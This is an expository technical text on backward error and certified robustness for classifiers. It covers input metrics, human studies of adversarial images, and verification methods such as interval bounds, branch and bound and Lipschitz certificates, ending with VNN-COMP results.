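A one-dimensional example shows how backward error compares with these definitions. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is their absolute difference. The reference function returns 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and 0 for the rest. The model returns 1 for inputs of 0.53 or more and for those from 0.10 to 0.12 inclusive, and 0 for the rest. Its boundary is therefore slightly too high, and it is also wrong on a short interval far from the boundary.

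| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Backward error | Model's output stays the same for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | up to 0.01 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.04 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | below 0.02 |
| 0.535 | 1 | 1 | 0 | up to 0.005 |

At 0.51 the model outputs 0, which is wrong even though it has a small backward error and can be certified. The nearest inputs for which 0 is the right answer lie just below 0.5, so the backward error is 0.01. (Strictly, the input has to move by slightly more than 0.01, because the right answer at 0.5 is 1. In such cases the backward error is the limit that the possible distances approach.) The model's output also stays the same for all input changes smaller than 0.02, so a correct certificate at radius 0.01 is possible.

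The model is also wrong at 0.11, where its output stays the same if the input changes by up to 0.01. No input below 0.5 has 1 as its right answer, so the backward error is 0.39. A certificate at radius 0.01 is possible here too, but it doesn't show that this mistake is much worse than the one at 0.51.

At the input 0.535, the model is right, so the backward error is 0, but a certificate at radius 0.01 is impossible because the model returns 0 at 0.525. The output at 0.11 has a certificate but a large backward error. Together, these examples prove that neither a certificate nor a small backward error implies the other.

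At 0.49 the model is right and its output is constant within 0.03, so it passes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests at that radius. It fails the exact-in-the-ball test because the right answer from 0.50 to 0.52 is 1 and the model returns 0. At 0.49 a perfect model would pass the exact-in-the-ball test at every radius, but it would fail the other two at radius 0.03 because its output would change at 0.5. In general, if the right answer changes somewhere inside a perturbation set, every model with a valid certificate for that set is wrong somewhere in it.

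### When a small backward error means that the answer is right

Let τ be the tolerance, and suppose the reference function has the same value at every input within τ of x. Suppose also that the model's output h(x) is exact for some input x′ within τ of x. Then the output is simply correct:

1. Since h(x) is exact for x′, h(x) = f(x′).
2. Since f is constant within τ of x, f(x′) = f(x).
3. Therefore h(x) = f(x).

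If a reference function is constant around an input, an output that is exact for a close enough input is also exact for the original. This rarely matters for numerical problems. The square root, for example, changes with every change in its input, so 1.4 can be exact for 1.96 without being the square root of 2. A classifier's reference function, however, is constant across large regions and jumps at the boundaries between them. Inside a region, its condition number is effectively zero, because a small enough change to the input doesn't change the correct label.

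A classifier's wrong label can therefore pass the backward error test only if the input is within the tolerance of a boundary of the reference function, where the right label changes. In the one-dimensional example with a tolerance of 0.02, the test accepts the mistakes from 0.50 to 0.52. It rejects those between 0.52 and 0.53 and all those on the island from 0.10 to 0.12. If every input between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the model is wrong 5% of the time, and the test accepts two-fifths of those mistakes.

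With more than two labels, a wrong answer near a boundary passes the test only if it is the label on the other side. For a badly written 7 that is almost a 1, the test could accept "1" but not "8", unless a figure that people read as an 8 is also close.

As in the numerical case, being exact for a nearby input excuses an error only if the actual input is uncertain. The answer 0 is defensible if 0.51 is a measurement that could be off by 0.05, but not if 0.51 is exact.

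How often the backward error test differs from an ordinary check for correctness depends on the data. Gourdeau's thesis contrasts two standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, classes such as "boat" and "dog" are far apart, so with a small tolerance the two tests give the same results. In MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, a few strokes can turn some threes into eights, and one figure in the thesis shows a digit that could be a one or a seven. For such images, the backward error test can accept an answer that the ordinary check would reject, but only if we know where the boundary between the classes is.

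### When people disagree about the boundary

People disagree most about these inputs. Diochnos and his co-authors mention experiments with images altered to confuse people who have little time to decide, and they consider "I do not know" a very plausible answer. If some labellers read a digit as a one and others as a seven, human judgement doesn't define a single f(x).

The usual fix is to take the majority's label, but a model can then appear to do better when an adversary may alter its inputs than when nobody does. The reviewer of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* raised this problem. Suppose 70% of people read certain figures as ones and 30% as sevens. A model that always agrees with the majority has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero at any radius, but if we score it against the label of one randomly chosen person, it is wrong on about 30% of these figures. The paradox arises because the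 first number uses the majority as its reference and the second uses individual labellers.

There are at least two alternatives to the majority label. One is to accept every label that a sizeable minority gives, so that f(x) is a set of labels and an output counts as exact if it belongs to the set. Another is to treat "I do not know" as a label.

The choice of reference function affects the backward error. In the one-dimensional example, suppose everybody agrees on 0 below 0.48 and on 1 above 0.52. Between those points, opinion is divided, and the majority switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5. The model returns 0 at 0.51.

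- With the majority's label as the reference, the backward error is 0.01.
- If f(x) contains both labels wherever opinion is divided, the backward error is 0, because 0 is already an acceptable answer at 0.51.
- If the right answer between 0.48 and 0.52 is "I do not know", the backward error is 0.03, because the nearest inputs with 0 as their right answer lie below 0.48.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the same output passes under the first two references and fails under the third. The tester therefore has to decide what to do when references disagree before looking at the model's outputs. Otherwise, they could pick the reference that makes the model look best.

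## Which inputs should count as nearby?

An output's backward error depends on the input metric d as much as on the reference function. For a small backward error to justify accepting the output, two inputs should be within the tolerance τ of each other under d if and only if they differ only in ways that are undetectable or unimportant.

For images, a difference is usually "unimportant" if people see the same thing in both. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) examines whether common metrics capture this. It calls a small distance sufficient for similarity if all images within that distance look alike, and necessary if all images that look alike are within it. If a small distance is not sufficient, the backward error test can accept an output that is right only for a visibly different image. The test can also reject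 an output that is right for an image nobody could tell from the original, if a small distance is not necessary.

### How common metrics rank the same changes

An image is a list of pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. There are several common ways to measure a change to it:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed.
- ℓ2 is ordinary length: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the square root.
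- ℓ∞ is the largest change in any single pixel.
- Componentwise relative change divides each pixel's change by its original value and takes the largest result. A pixel with the value zero may not change at all.
- Geometric measures record how far the image has moved or turned.
- Perceptual measures try to imitate human judgement. The structural similarity index, SSIM, gives two images a score of at most 1, and a higher score means that they are more alike.

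The table compares three changes to a black image of 10 by 10 pixels. The image has a vertical grey stripe, one pixel wide, whose pixels have the value 0.8.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.05 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | not allowed |
| Darken one stripe pixel from 0.8 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Move the stripe one pixel to the right | 20 | 3.58 | 0.80 | not allowed |

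Darkening one pixel is eight times as large a change as brightening the whole image under ℓ∞, but a hundredth as large under ℓ0. Moving the stripe is the largest of the three changes under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, although a viewer might not notice it.

The same thing happens with real photographs. Sharif and colleagues describe small colour photographs of a dog and a horse that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. This changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers that make up each photograph, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87, close to the maximum of 1. The pictures still looked like a dog and a horse, but a neural network labelled them a cat and a truck. Two images can therefore look similar even when the distance between them under these metrics is large.

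SSIM doesn't solve the problem. It gave the two horse pictures a score of only 0.36. It gave 0.95 to a pair of portraits that differed by a face swap between the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, but only 0.87 to a portrait and a noisy copy of it.

### Small changes that people notice

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 people in total, to find out whether a small distance is enough. Each person labelled 25 small images. Some people saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a neural network, and others saw images altered by a similar amount but meant to fool people as well. The percentages below are the share of answers that matched the original label.

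| Metric and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, handwritten digits | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the photographs, an algorithm searched for changes that kept the SSIM score either high or low. In the ℓ2 study, people were right 89% of the time on one set of altered photographs and 57% on the other. Both sets were at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals, so a rule based only on that distance cannot separate them.

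The tolerances may have been too large. In the ℓ∞ study, even the changes that were supposed to be imperceptible lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller tolerances might make it impossible to fool people, but they point out that algorithms might then also fail to find attacks on the network. That drawback matters for studying attacks but not for choosing a tolerance for the backward error test.

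### When the digit changes and the output does not

If a certified model is right about an image, it must be wrong about every image in the perturbation set that has a different right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call these images invariance-based adversarial examples. Each is an altered input x′ near x for which the model's output stays the same, h(x′) = h(x), but the right answer changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x).

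For example, one simple classifier turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before it classifies a digit. Most pixels in the MNIST digits are already close to 0 or 1, so changing them by less than about 0.5 rarely affects the output. But if somebody draws an extra stroke with a brightness of 0.45, the classifier turns it black even though people can see it. A 1 and a 4 can therefore end up as the same image after this step.

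Jacobsen and colleagues made such images automatically. Starting from a test image, say an 8, they searched the training images for the closest example of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. They then copied into the 8 only those parts of the difference that seemed necessary to change the digit. On average, this altered about 26 pixels. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and for 48 of 100 altered images at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. (A follow-up paper gives 55, but its counts for the same hundred images add up to 107.)

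That follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), also tested a certified model. The model came with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, it returns the original label whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.4. Within that limit, the automatic method changed the label that people gave to 37 of 100 images. The model returned the original label for 96 of the 100 but agreed with people on only 63%, about what one would expect if it ignored the changes. On 50 images that a team member had edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the model's output would stay the same, even when the changes to an image made a different label correct.

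These images are also a problem for the backward error test. One figure shows a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. If a model returned "5" for the original 3, the ℓ0 backward error would be at most 20, so a tolerance of 20 pixels would accept the mistake. People read 88% of the hand-edited images as a different digit from the original, so an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.4 would accept at least one wrong label for 88% of the originals. People in the same study agreed almost unanimously about unaltered digits, so the originals were not ambiguous.

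Training for robustness made the errors more common. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the images whose label had changed within the 0.4 limit, but one of the robust models agreed on only 8%. Networks trained to resist larger changes did worse on these images than networks trained to resist smaller ones.

In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a nearly invisible change to an entire photograph of a tennis ball has an ℓ2 size of 24.3, while removing the ball has a size of 23.2. Any ℓ2 tolerance large enough to include the nearly invisible change therefore also includes removing the ball.

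### How people label attacked photographs

A limit of 0.4 is very large for a photograph. A common ℓ∞ limit for the photographs in CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to resist changes of this size. Their best model correctly classified 74% of the test images under a standard set of attacks. They then ran a small study in which people labelled attacked images that had fooled this model.

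Based on people's answers, an estimated 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. In one case, people no longer agreed that a picture labelled "horse" showed a horse. The attacks had fooled the model on 26% of the images, so more than a third of its apparent errors may have come from images that no longer fit their label. A benchmark that keeps the original labels counts the model as wrong on these images even if it gives the same answer as people do.

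The estimate depends on which model was attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment in which images made to attack a robust network fooled people more easily than images made to attack an ordinary one. So the 10% doesn't measure how often a random change of the same size would alter what people see. But it shows that 8/255 is not always a safe tolerance, because a single image that fools people is enough for a wrong label to pass the backward error test.

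### Are images of different things far apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images with different labels in standard datasets and found them larger than the perturbation radii researchers usually use. In principle, a classifier could therefore label every image in such a dataset correctly and give the same label to every input within the usual radius of it.

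For 87% of test images, for example, the certified digit model is proven to return the original label everywhere within 0.4 of the image. If two of these images had different labels and were 0.8 apart or less, the image halfway between them would be within 0.4 of both, and the model would have to give it two labels. So any two with different labels must be more than 0.8 apart, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

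Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares pairs of digits under several metrics, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair of different digits, measured by the sum of all pixel changes, is a 7 and a 9. They differ by 0.996 in at least one pixel, so they are almost as far apart as possible under ℓ∞, but their ℓ2 distance is only 3.21. A noisy copy of the 7, with each of its 784 pixels changed by 0.3, has an ℓ2 distance of 8.4 from the original, so the 9 is closer to the 7 than the noisy copy is under ℓ2. Goodfellow uses such comparisons to argue against ℓ2, though he adds that other examples can favour other metrics.

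However, these distances are all between collected images, and a perturbation set also contains images that nobody has collected. The image halfway between a 3 and a 7 is at most 0.5 from each, even if the two digits are as far apart as possible. A uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every image.

The MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large collection of such images might contain nothing like their hand-edited digits. So the distance from x to the nearest collected image with a different label is only an upper bound on how far x must move before the right answer changes. For most of the digits this bound is above 0.8, but the hand edits usually changed the right answer within 0.4.

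The search for x′ should include the altered images if the true input could be anything a person might write and scan. If the true input must be another clean, centred digit, the search should exclude them because they are impossible inputs, like a magnetic force that speeds up a particle.

### Why a perfect metric would already solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance metric would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a metric aligned with the right labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a metric and one labelled example of each digit, you could give every new image the label of the closest example, which by definition would always be right.

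The backward error test requires less of a distance measure than alignment does. Alignment requires any two pictures of dogs to be closer to each other than either is to any picture of a cat, however different the dogs look. The test only needs to identify differences too small to detect or to matter, and it doesn't use distances far above the tolerance. But if "too small to matter" means "too small to change the correct label", the tester needs to know where the label changes, which again requires the reference function.

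### Letting the radius depend on the input

A single tolerance can also be too large for some inputs and smaller than necessary for others. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs. Sharif and colleagues suggested a separate tolerance for each image. They added that this would require either an automatic way to set the tolerances or asking people about every image.

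*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) proposes setting a radius automatically for each labelled example. The radius is the distance to the nearest example with a different label, multiplied by a constant c of at most 1/2. The model should return the example's own label for every input within that radius.

Four points in a plane show why a fixed radius can be a poor definition of "nearby". Two are on the left, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and two are on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. The correct label is 1 for the two points above height 1 and 0 for the other two. A model with its boundary at height 1 labels all four correctly, but the boundary is only 0.1 from the lower point on the right, even though the next point above that one is 1.1 away. A fixed radius can't correct this. If the radius is larger than 0.1, the regions around the two points on the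 left overlap and require contradictory labels. If it is 0.1, the model already passes, so the test gives no reason to move the boundary.

With c = 1/2, the rule gives the points on the left a radius of 0.1 and those on the right a radius of 0.55. To satisfy the rule, the boundary has to rise from height 1 on the left to 1.45 on the right. Perturbation sets with different labels never overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two points.

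Chowdhury and Urner also prove that the rule does no harm in one simple case. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest example. If every input has a single right label, and the examples include extra points drawn from the perturbation sets, collecting enough data can still make the classifier's error rate as small as desired.

The rule has the same weakness as the separation measurements, because the nearest example with a different label may be much further away than the nearest possible input with a different right answer. It also still needs an underlying metric, and under ℓ2, removing the tennis ball is still a smaller change than adding invisible noise.

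The rule is also wrong for the backward error test because it is meant to give a radius within which the right answer is constant, whereas the tolerance should describe how inaccurate the input may be. If the true input could lie on either side of a boundary, the data don't determine the label, and shrinking the tolerance to fit the labels would hide this.

### Metrics based on how the input was produced

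Sometimes the way an input came about determines which changes are plausible. Beerens and Higham take this approach to handwriting when they turn a 7 into an "8" for their network by altering only the existing ink. Blank paper has the value 0 and full ink the value 1, and the change to each pixel must satisfy

|Δxᵢ| ≤ ε xᵢ.

With ε = 10%, a pixel at 0.8 may change by up to 0.08, and a blank pixel cannot change at all. This is the componentwise backward error used for the linear systems above, with each pixel's allowance proportional to its own value. The physical reason is that blotting pens, uneven paper and varying pressure affect the ink but not the blank paper.

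Their first algorithm of this type minimises ε, the largest relative change to any pixel. Changing the other inked pixels by up to the same proportion does not increase ε, and large areas turned noticeably grey. A second algorithm also leaves blank pixels unchanged but minimises the ℓ2 size of the change, and its results look more like natural variation in the ink.

The choice of metric affects which wrong label is closest. Beerens and Higham attacked 1,000 digits with and without the restriction to existing ink, using the network itself as the reference. For 9s, the restriction raised the share of cases in which "4" was the closest wrong label from 23% to 63%, and lowered the share for "7" from 42% to 24%. They explain that removing ink from the top of a 9's loop leaves a common form of the digit 4.

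The condition number has to use the same metric as the backward error. Images with a higher condition number generally needed smaller changes to fool the network, but the correlation was weak, at −0.52 for ℓ2 changes and about −0.33 for relative changes. Beerens and Higham suggest that the relative changes were larger, which made the straight-line approximation less accurate.

If people's judgement is the reference instead, allowing changes only to existing ink makes the test much stricter. It rejects the answer "8" for an image of a 7 at any tolerance, because closing the loops of an 8 would require adding ink to blank paper.

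The metric leaves out some ordinary accidents, such as a stray dot or a stroke that starts one pixel further to the left. The physical argument establishes which pixels may change but not by how much, so choosing ε would require measuring how much the ink varies when the same person writes the same digit many times.

For a sensor, the manufacturer's specification may already give the size of the error. Suppose a model receives a temperature of 20.0 °C, accurate to 0.5 °C, and a pressure of 300 kPa, accurate to 2 kPa. A suitable metric divides each change by its own allowance and takes the larger result:

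d(x, x′) = max( |ΔT| / 0.5, |ΔP| / 2 ).

Every input at a distance of 1 or less is consistent with the specification. If the model's output is exact for 20.3 °C and 299 kPa, the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.5, so the backward error is at most 0.6. An ℓ2 distance on the raw numbers would add degrees to kilopascals and would change if the pressure were in pascals.

Image files have a known precision too. An 8-bit file stores brightness in 256 levels, so rounding can move a pixel by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual radius of 8/255 is 16 times as large, and the 0.1 that Sharif and colleagues tested is about 50 times as large. Rounding alone can't justify either tolerance. Camera noise, which an engineer could measure by photographing the same scene repeatedly, might justify part of the difference.

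A separate allowance for each pixel can still include impossible images. If the light changes, all the pixels become brighter or darker together. Allowances wide enough to cover this also let neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, which a change in the light would not cause. Treating overall brightness as one unknown, with a small rounding error for each pixel, gives a much smaller perturbation set.

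## How can a model's output be proved constant around an input?

Testing can rarely cover every point of a perturbation set, so a certificate needs an argument that covers them all at once. A network small enough to check by hand shows how such arguments work.

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

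a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
score = b − a − 0.7

The model answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5), a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so the score is 0.3 and the answer is "yes". Suppose each coordinate could be off by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Certifying the answer means proving that the score is positive everywhere in this square.

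### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the calculation with a range. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.7. This range includes negative scores, so the proof fails.

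The answer may still be the same everywhere in the square. The lower bound combines the smallest possible b, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the largest possible a, which requires x₁ = 1.1, and no single input has both values of x₁.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a verification algorithm sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm returns "true". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "false" only when the property fails. Interval bounds are sound because the real score always lies inside the computed range, but they are incomplete because they can fail to prove a property that holds. Checking a thousand random inputs and returning "true" if none of them changed the answer would be unsound.

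### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps a and b as formulas in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. Both units have positive inputs throughout the square, so

score = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.7 = 2x₂ − 0.7.

The x₁ terms cancel. With x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, the score lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which certifies the answer "yes".

This was easy because ReLU did nothing. It is harder when the input to a unit can be either positive or negative, in which case the unit is called unstable. Take the input (0.5, 0.5), where the score is also 0.3, and let each coordinate vary by 0.12. The difference z = x₁ − x₂ now runs from −0.24 to 0.24, so a = ReLU(z) has a bend in the middle of its range. Linear relaxation encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

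αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In this case it gives a ≤ z/2 + 0.12, and substituting that into the score gives

score ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.82.

The right-hand side has its minimum, −0.06, when both inputs are 0.38. So the proof fails, although the bound is better than the −0.18 from intervals. The true minimum is +0.06. The whole gap of 0.12 comes from the upper line, which is 0.12 too high at z = 0.

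In a deep network, a program makes the same replacement at every unstable unit and carries the lines through the layers to the output. The errors can add up, but choosing α well reduces them. Every value of α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can safely search for the best one.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. For the square around (0.5, 0.5), the natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

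- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then a = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.06.
- If x₁ < x₂, then a = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.06.

The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is certified.

A verifier can also cut up the inputs. In the first square, with both units active, the lower bound from intervals works out as

2 × (lowest x₂) − (width of the x₁ range) − 0.7.

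Halving the x₁ range raises the bound from −0.1 to 0, and halving again raises it to 0.05, so four strips are enough for a proof by intervals alone. Cutting the x₂ range instead would never work, because the strip that touches x₂ = 0.4 would still have the bound −0.1. A good choice of cuts can therefore save a lot of work.

The "bound" half of the name refers to the pieces that need no more splitting, which the program can discard once they have a positive lower bound. If the program finds an input with a score of zero or less, it has a counterexample and can stop. For example, if the inputs could be off by 0.2, it might find (1, 0.3), where the score is −0.1.

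Apart from rounding errors, branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it runs long enough. After enough splits, every unit is either always on or always off within a given piece. The network is then a linear function on that piece, and standard algorithms can find its exact minimum. But n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

### Why complete verification is NP-complete

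No known algorithm avoids this growth in every case, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. In their October 2026 review *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues credit Guy Katz and four co-authors with proving in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The NP-complete question is whether the perturbation set contains a counterexample. Given an on/off pattern of the units, one can quickly check whether it allows a counterexample, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a pattern in every case. A method that did so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

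One of these problems is 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A small ReLU network can represent it. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The unit

ReLU(q − p − r)

equals 1 if p and r are false and q is true, which is the only way to violate the clause. For every other choice of true and false it equals 0. Adding one such unit for each clause gives a total that is zero exactly when all the clauses hold.

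Fractional inputs such as p = 0.5 need a separate check. The expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the network also sums this expression over all its inputs. Some input makes both totals zero if and only if the formula has a solution. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have solutions. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can also expose mistakes in the verifiers.

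NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier. The difficulty even depends on how somebody writes the network down. In the first square, b = x₁ + x₂ stays between 1.3 and 1.7, so its unit is stable. But there b also equals

1.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x₁ − x₂),

which has two unstable units. A program called Relusplitter makes changes of this kind to produce harder test problems, and the function that the network computes stays the same.

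### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Instead of following ranges through the network, one can limit how fast the score can change at all. Moving the input of the small network by some ℓ2 distance changes the pair (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) by exactly √2 times as much, because

(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)² = 2(x₁² + x₂²).

ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and the final subtraction, b − a, multiplies it by at most √2. Combined with the earlier factor of √2, this means the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √2 × √2 = 2.

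At (1, 0.5) the score is 0.3, so it can't fall to zero until the input has moved by at least 0.3/2 = 0.15. The corners of the first square are √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141 away, so the certificate covers the whole square. The certified radius can't be any larger, because the score is exactly zero at (1, 0.35), which is 0.15 away. The calculation takes one run of the network and a constant that only has to be computed once.

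The certificate is weaker elsewhere. At (0.5, 0.5) the radius is also 0.15, but the corners of the square with half-width 0.12 are 0.170 away, so the Lipschitz certificate doesn't cover them, although branch and bound proved that the answer is the same there. At (0.2, 0.9) the score is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.2. The nearest input with the answer "no" is 0.28 away, because the score changes more slowly in that region than the Lipschitz constant allows.

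For a classifier with several classes, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up replaces the single score. The radius is this gap divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant. The extra √2 accounts for one score falling while the other rises.

Multiplying the layers' constants gave the exact constant for the small network, but in general the product can be a large overestimate. Suppose one layer stretches only x₁ tenfold and the next stretches only x₂ tenfold. The product of their constants is 100, but together they stretch every distance by a factor of exactly 10. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that such bounds can be very loose and lead to extremely small certified radii.

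A large gap between a model's scores doesn't prove that its output is constant around an input. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, with a network that has a Lipschitz constant of 1. ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph, but the gap disappears within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

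Designers therefore build the limit into the network. An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves all lengths, so the product for a stack of orthogonal layers is exactly 1. Keeping the matrices orthogonal is difficult because training changes them. LipNeXt does this by moving each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices rather than in a straight line. It combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some channels by one position, which also preserves lengths.

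A certificate divides by a constant to get its radius, so underestimating the constant makes the certified radius too large and the certificate unsound. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way of estimating a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. A program that stops the method early therefore underestimates the constant.

Some layers, such as attention, have no finite constant. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, multiplies parts of the input by one another. Like x², it becomes steeper without limit as its input grows. Some modified versions have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. Bound propagation can still handle attention over a small region, because the steepness is limited there. VNN-COMP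 includes two image transformers, but they have only two and three layers.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the available Lipschitz bounds for ordinary pretrained networks vacuous. They guarantee that a changed answer will be caught, rather than that the answer will stay the same. In the small network, a shift of at most 0.05 changes the score by at most 0.1. If such a shift turns a "yes" into a "no", the new score must lie between −0.1 and 0. A system that refuses to answer whenever the score is within 0.1 of zero will therefore catch every such change.

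But the system also rejects unaltered inputs with small scores. With a radius of 0.5, one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered images on one CIFAR-10 network. Training the network against attacks reduced this to 32.2%. For networks without a valid global constant, their detectors use a local estimate, which supports a formal guarantee for only some of the attacks they detect.

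### Working backwards from an output

All the methods so far start with a set of inputs and bound the outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast them with backward analysis, which starts with an output and looks for its preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to it.

For the small network, one can write it down completely. The answer is "yes" in two regions:

- where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 0.35
- where x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0.7

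The answer is "no" everywhere else. If the model is its own reference function, the backward error of "no" at an input is the distance from that input to the "no" region. This distance is 0.15 at (1, 0.5) and 0.28 at (0.2, 0.9). Anyone who has the preimage can find the backward error at any other input without a new search through the network.

Computing an exact preimage is impractical for large networks because they have far too many linear pieces, so preimage methods usually compute approximations. Some approximations contain only inputs that provably lead to "no", but may miss some of those inputs. The distance to such a set is an upper bound on the backward error, as is the distance to a successful attack. If the set instead provably contains every "no" input but may include others, the distance to it is a lower bound, like the one a certificate gives.

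Preimages also show how much of a perturbation set changes the answer when a certificate is impossible. If both inputs can be off by 0.2 around (1, 0.5), x₂ runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the answer changes only where x₂ is 0.35 or less. The model still answers "yes" in 87.5% of the square. Whether that is good enough depends on how likely the inputs in the other 12.5% are.

To judge whether "no" is right, we would instead need its preimage under the reference function. A program can compute that preimage only if somebody has written the function as a formula or a network.

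### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. In July 2026 the organisers ran 13 programs on equally expensive cloud computers. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit, and a smaller track had 245 more. In many of the problems, the program must determine whether a network's label stays constant around an image. Others involve collision warnings for aircraft, the remaining life of machine parts or the stability of controllers.

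A program gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best program on each benchmark gets 100.

The 2025 competition used the same scoring. It had 16 regular benchmarks and ranked seven programs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows some of the programs' results for the two years.

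| Program | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Regular problems solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 3,108 (92.1%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2,679 (79.4%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 2,637 (78.2%) |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,991 (59.0%) |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,776 (52.7%) |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 1,551 (46.0%) |

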